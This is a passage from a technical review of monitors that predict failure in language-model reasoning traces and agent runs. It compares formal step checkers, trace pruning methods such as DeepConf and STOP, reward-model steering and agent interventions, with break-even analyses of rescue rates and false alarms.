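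| FaithSieve | While checking | Scans the whole proof first, then checks slowly |
| PRoSFI | After the model finishes | Needs formal premises and a specially trained model |
| LeanPRM | Only when labelling training data | May flag a proof for being unfinished |
| FoVer | Only when labelling training data | Learned from simple formal problems |
| LeanSide | While the student is writing | Relies on lemmas prepared for expected solutions |

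Some of these obstacles look easy to remove. PRoSFI's records list the earlier facts each step uses, so a prover could check each step as soon as the model writes it. FaithSieve's individual checks also use only earlier facts, and a developer could rerun its scan whenever the trace grows. But a single proof attempt can take up to ten minutes, so the reasoning model would often finish before the result arrived.

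LeanPRM's labels count a proof that stops before reaching its conclusion as wrong at the last step. In one example, a verifier with longer training flagged step 19 of a proof that stopped after 19 sound steps. A live monitor checks proofs before they are finished, so one of this kind might flag the latest step each time. Training on proofs cut off at random points might fix this, but the researchers haven't tested it.

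Ordinary traces also contain much that none of these methods can check. Geometry and combinatorics are hard to express in Lean, and a guess or a plan such as "maybe try induction" contains no claim to prove. In physics, a proof can show that a result follows from an equation, but not that the equation describes the situation.

Checking steps also doesn't reveal dead ends like those in the previous section. LeanSide is designed to mark a step green if Lean can prove it, so a student can follow a useless approach and see only green marks until the first false step. The system reports when the verified steps don't yet form a complete proof, but it would report the same for a good proof the student hasn't finished.

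## What happens when systems act on early flags

A monitor that predicts failure well can still make a system worse. Its flag may come too late to help, or may interrupt a trace that would have recovered. If the system starts again, the new attempt may fail too. The only way to find out whether the monitor helps is to run the same tasks with and without it.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, did this for agents and reduced the comparison to three rates. The agent fails a share p of tasks without the monitor. Intervention turns a share r of those failures into successes, and a share d of the successes into failures. The success rate therefore changes by

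p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervening helps only when p is greater than d/(r + d). Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and interventions rescue 30% of the failures but spoil 25% of the successes. The agent gains 12 points and loses 15. It would have to fail more than 45% of its tasks before the monitor paid off.

The rates r and d depend on both the monitor and what the system does after a flag. Dropping one of 64 parallel attempts does almost no harm, but interrupting the only attempt can do serious harm.

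### Dropping some of many attempts

Pruning saves computation by stopping the least promising of many traces early. Liao and colleagues did this when they dropped traces that began weakly before a vote on the answer.

Pruning can work even with a poor monitor. Suppose 32 of 64 traces would end correctly, and the monitor discards 80% of the good traces and 90% of the bad ones. If the system ran only one trace per question, this monitor would stop four out of five successes. With 64 traces, it leaves about six good ones and three bad ones, so the right answer should win the vote more easily than before. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, the chance of losing all 32 good traces is below 0.1%, but the chance of losing every good trace rises to 41% on a hard question where only four of the 64 would succeed. The monitor could also discard every good trace if they share a method that it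 scores badly.

The best-known early pruning method is DeepConf, which Yichao Fu and colleagues introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025). At each token, DeepConf measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour a few candidates, and averages this over a sliding window of recent tokens. The model first finishes a small batch of traces, and DeepConf sets a threshold using the lowest window average from each. It then stops any later trace whose window average falls below the threshold. It chooses the answer by a vote among the traces that finish, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

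DeepConf needs no training, but it relies on a model's more confident traces being better, and they aren't always. Iwase and colleagues tested several of its measures on finished traces by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The measure based on the least confident tenth of a trace had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.64 across benchmarks for GPT-OSS-120B, where 0.5 is chance. For Ministral3-14B, the AUROCs were 0.33 to 0.40, which means that the right attempts tended to be less confident than the wrong ones. Pruning that model's traces by confidence would probably have removed the better ones.

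Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer called STOP in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*. The reasoning model writes the first 2,048 tokens of 64 traces. The system then adds a few special tokens to each prefix, and a small add-on to the model turns the activations at those tokens into a score. Only the eight highest-scoring traces continue. To train STOP, the researchers sampled 32 continuations from each prefix and used the share that succeeded as the target, so the score estimates a prefix's chance of success. A check takes 0.20 seconds, compared with 1.13 seconds for a separate judge that rereads the text, because STOP reuses what the model has already computed.

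| Questions and model | Accuracy of all 64 traces | Accuracy of 8 kept by raw confidence | Accuracy of 8 kept by STOP | Tokens saved by STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B | 22.8% | 23.8% | 26.7% | 74% |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 39.7% | 41.7% | 42.5% | 72% |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 70.4% | 72.9% | 80% |
| AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | 71.0% | 70.8% | 75.4% | 72% |
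| GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B | 33.1% | 35.0% | 48.4% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B | 65.6% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 48% |

Eight traces chosen at random would, on average, match the accuracies in the first column. Because every question keeps eight traces, STOP must be detecting differences between attempts at the same question, rather than telling hard questions from easy ones. Most of the early signals in this report failed to do that. The gains are largest on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. But GPT-OSS-20B's traces on that test average only about 4,300 tokens, so many prefixes may already contain an answer, and STOP may partly be judging that answer.

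The token savings are weak evidence that the scorer works, since dropping any 56 traces after 2,048 tokens saves about as much. Pruning by raw confidence came within one percentage point of STOP's savings in every row of the results table. A better test is to compare STOP with ordinary voting that uses the same number of tokens. With GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, voting reached 84% without pruning and nearly 90% with STOP, a difference of about two questions out of 30. Bi and colleagues also entered a 50-problem competition, using GPT-OSS-120B with tools. The system scored 39 without pruning, 42 when it started 24 traces and kept eight, and 43 when it started 16 and kept eight. These are single scores, so luck could explain part of the difference.

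Stopping a failing trace can save more tokens than stopping an average one, because wrong traces can run longer. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) reports an AIME problem on which wrong traces averaged 42,500 tokens and right ones 35,300. Its method scores the activations at every step boundary, so the system can prune at any point instead of at one fixed length. Iwase and colleagues save tokens without stopping any trace early. Their vote gives more weight to answers that come up again in the regeneration test described earlier. The weighted vote needed fewer traces, so it matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens in the median case.

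### Choosing each step by its score

A system can also use step scores to steer a single trace. The model proposes several versions of the next step, a process reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. Because it keeps only one path, a bad choice affects every later step.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models. Each model proposed five versions of every step, and the verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which did well at finding errors in finished solutions. The table gives accuracy for a single ordinary attempt, then with steering.

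| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |
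| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |

Steering helped the four ordinary mathematical models on every benchmark but lowered eight of the nine results for the reasoning models. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench. That gain contradicts the paper's statement that steering consistently fails to help these models. Most of the drops are small and the paper gives no error bars, so there is stronger evidence that steering doesn't help reasoning models than that it harms them.

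The gains for the ordinary models may also be overstated. Steering generates about five candidates for each step, but it was compared with a single attempt. A vote among five complete attempts would be a fairer baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got at least one of four ordinary attempts right on 42% of OlympiadBench problems, so choosing well among finished answers might have beaten the 36.4% from steering.

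Dontsov and colleagues think the verifier reacts to the style of reasoning models' text because it learned from more conventional solutions. They trained simple probes to predict the verifier's final score from each of its layers. For ordinary solutions, the score became predictable only in the later layers. For reasoning traces, a probe on the second layer already explained more than 60% of the variation, which suggests surface details were enough to predict much of the score. They then broke the verifier's activations into separate features and found 50 that were much more active on reasoning traces. Forty of these responded to text details such as spacing, punctuation and special characters.

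This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers selected features that distinguish reasoning traces from other text, so it isn't surprising that many concern formatting. They didn't test whether removing these features improved the scores. Another possible cause is that some process reward models, as Yang and colleagues found, reject solutions in which the reasoning model corrected an error. Such a reward model could steer a reasoning model away from checking its own work.

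Bi and colleagues' later results show that scores can help reasoning models, the only kind they tested. STOP was trained on prefixes generated by those same models, which fits the view that the mismatch in training text was the problem. But STOP chooses among whole attempts, so its success doesn't show that choosing every step would work.

### Interrupting an agent

An agent usually makes one attempt at a time, so other attempts can't outvote a wrong flag. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small, 0.6-billion-parameter critic to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail its task. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks, but the samples came from only 21 tasks, so some of that score may reflect task difficulty.

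When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. On HotpotQA, no version improved any of the three agents.

| Agent | No monitor | Best real intervention | Undoing actions, with perfect failure prediction | Better of two full runs, perfectly chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
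| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost more than 25 points with interventions. They turned its successes into failures at 7.3 times the rate they turned its failures into successes, so they would help only if it failed more than about 88% of tasks without them, and it failed only 36%. Nearly all the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. After an undo, the agent often dropped that answer and searched unnecessarily.

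A better critic wouldn't have helped much. Even if the system intervened only on runs that would fail, the gain would be only 4 to 8 points (third column), because most of those runs also failed after an undo. Choosing the better of two complete runs could gain more, but it takes twice as much compute, and the figures assume that someone can always tell which run is right.

For Qwen-3-8B, the critic's timing was barely better than chance. Undoing actions at random, about as often as the critic did, gave 49.0%. The critic gave 51.0% at the same setting and 54.0% at its best threshold. A rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step gave 53.0%.

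Intervention helped where failure was very common. In a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89%. Interventions rescued 12% of the failures but turned 56% of the successes into failures, so they would help overall only if more than 82% of tasks failed without them. Because the pilot's failure rate was above that threshold, a gain was expected, and on the full set of 202 tasks warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot like this before turning on a monitor.

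### Research agents that change direction

Letting an agent finish can be better than stopping it early. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on three research benchmarks: BrowseComp, whose questions take long web searches to answer; a Chinese counterpart; and text questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent could make up to 80 tool calls to search the web and read pages, and it attempted every question eight times.

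The researchers recorded the model's stated confidence at each step, along with four measures based on token probabilities. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated failures from successes with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

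These halfway signals would make poor alarms. Flagging every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flags were right. Because 62% of all runs failed, flagging every run would have been almost as accurate. At the end of the run, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flags were right.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to agents changing direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize, and its confidence fell from 70% to 60%. These early scores applied to searches that the agent soon abandoned. It then combined the clues, found the right person and finished at 95%.

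A program that looks for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one change of direction in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the final answer was right (correlations below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5. In a check with one model on BrowseComp, the pattern held separately for easy, medium and hard questions. A live monitor can't use this directly, because the last change of direction can't be identified until the run ends.

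The wording of the confidence question may also be partly responsible. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. Two other prompts asked about the final answer if the agent continued on its current path. They gave the same pattern, but the researchers tried them with only one model. None of the prompts asked how likely the agent was to succeed if it could still change direction, which is what a forecasting monitor needs to estimate.

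Results on coding tasks fit the explanation. On TerminalBench, where agents run commands that can change files, only 50% of runs changed direction, and the AUROC of confidence stated halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. An agent that has changed files can't drop an approach as easily as one that has only read web pages. But the two kinds of task differ in many other ways, so this doesn't establish the cause.

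Li and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on low confidence, using two of the models. One method pauses the agent when its confidence drops below 80% and prompts it to reflect and plan again. The other lets it finish and starts a new attempt if its final confidence is below 90%, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With similar numbers of steps, retrying after the agent finished was more accurate for both models on all three benchmarks, and accuracy kept rising with more retries. The methods differ in what they do as well as when they act, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A test that restarted runs from the beginning at the halfway point would help separate the effect of timing from the effect of starting over.

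A second model, GLM-5.1, gave a better early signal. It read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs up to a given point and checked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches.

| Share of the run completed | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence | AUROC of the outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The outside monitor was better until the agent finished, when the agent's own confidence became much more accurate. But this was a small experiment with one agent on one benchmark. The AUROC pools different questions, and hard questions lead to more failed searches, so the monitor may partly be measuring difficulty. The researchers didn't use the monitor's flags to stop or restart any runs.

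### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Some agent monitors use only the order of actions and none of the text. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each step to a label such as "search", "edit" or "execute" and count how often each action follows another in successful and failed runs. A new run looks risky if its sequence is more typical of failed runs. On runs by SWE-agent, which repairs software, the monitor ranked failing runs as riskier than successful ones from partial records and could trigger a stop well before the end.

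Stopping runs that are flagged early can save computation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts unpromising runs. It used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Such a saving can still not be worthwhile if the restarts fail or if false alarms stop runs that would have produced valuable results.

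Restarts can also make a poor monitor look useful, because even a restart triggered by a random alarm gives the agent another chance. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions over the same number of attempts.

A monitor with no false alarms would be safe to act on even if it caught few failures, since d would be 0. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) worked out how many false alarms are too many for more realistic monitors, using simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. Their method saves the full state of the robot and the simulator every few steps, then returns to each saved state and tries different actions from there, which is equivalent to sampling new continuations from a prefix. The experiments used 128,340 of these restarts.

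Whether an alarm came too late depended on what the robot could do next. In one set of 66 failures by a strong robot model, 14 had a point from which continuing would probably have succeeded at least half the time. The number rose to 34 if the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, opened its gripper if necessary and pulled back. The script did worse than continuing with a deliberately weakened version of the model, where 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by continuing and only 41 with the script.

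The researchers also calculated the resources used in stopping the robot and resetting it for a new attempt, counting a reset as 1 unit and the running time of a typical successful attempt as 0.1. In the main test, failures ran for 220 steps before they timed out, while the monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average. Stopping at that point saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 units, but not the reset, which a failed attempt needs anyway. A false alarm used about 1.24 units on an unnecessary reset and another attempt.

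The robot failed 13.7% of the time, or about 0.16 times for every success, and the monitor caught 88% of the failures. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore

0.16 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

The developers had tuned the monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but on new data the rate was 7.25%. Using it was therefore worse than never intervening. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the robot model and when the false alarms occurred.

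In the main tests, no real monitor was shown to do better than never intervening, even though the monitors had passed the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. One reason is that every failure in the data was a timeout, so the length of a finished attempt was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly. Results were better where failures were common. On the weakened robot models, one type of monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests.

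These particular limits don't apply to text, because a language model can start again without resetting anything. A false alarm on a text trace wastes the discarded work and risks a failed new attempt. A developer can still do the same calculation with these losses, as with the cost-based thresholds earlier in the report.

### Predicting whether help will work

Two unfinished runs can be equally likely to fail but need different responses. One agent may have made a mistake that a restart would avoid, while another may be facing a task it can't do. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a monitor to predict how much an intervention would help. They replayed agents up to a given point, tried different actions from the same state and used the results as training labels.

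On ALFWorld, this reduced regret, the value lost by not choosing the best action, from 0.51 to 0.09. The comparison monitor used the same inputs and the same type of model but learned to predict failure, so the improvement came from changing what the monitor learned to predict. The gains on two reasoning benchmarks were small. The method can help only where intervening makes a difference, and collecting the labels requires a system that can return to the same state and try something else.

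Even a correct and timely flag may not contain enough information to help. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 states in which an agent had just made a mistake of its own. Twelve models then continued from these states with no help, with a notice that something was wrong, with the location of the mistake, or with instructions for repairing it. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with repair instructions.

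On BFCL, one of the three sets of tasks, telling the agent that it had made a mistake, or where, made almost no difference. Repair instructions increased the number of runs in which the agent corrected its mistake from 10 to 70, out of 228 where a fix was known to exist, but only 37 of those 70 runs also completed the task. This limits the value of step-level monitors for agents, because most of these monitors can at best locate the mistake.

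Some mistakes could not be corrected. Where Dokme and colleagues could identify exactly when correction became impossible, it was when the agent took the mistaken action. To prevent such a mistake, a monitor has to judge the action before the agent takes it, which is the task *StepSafe* sets.
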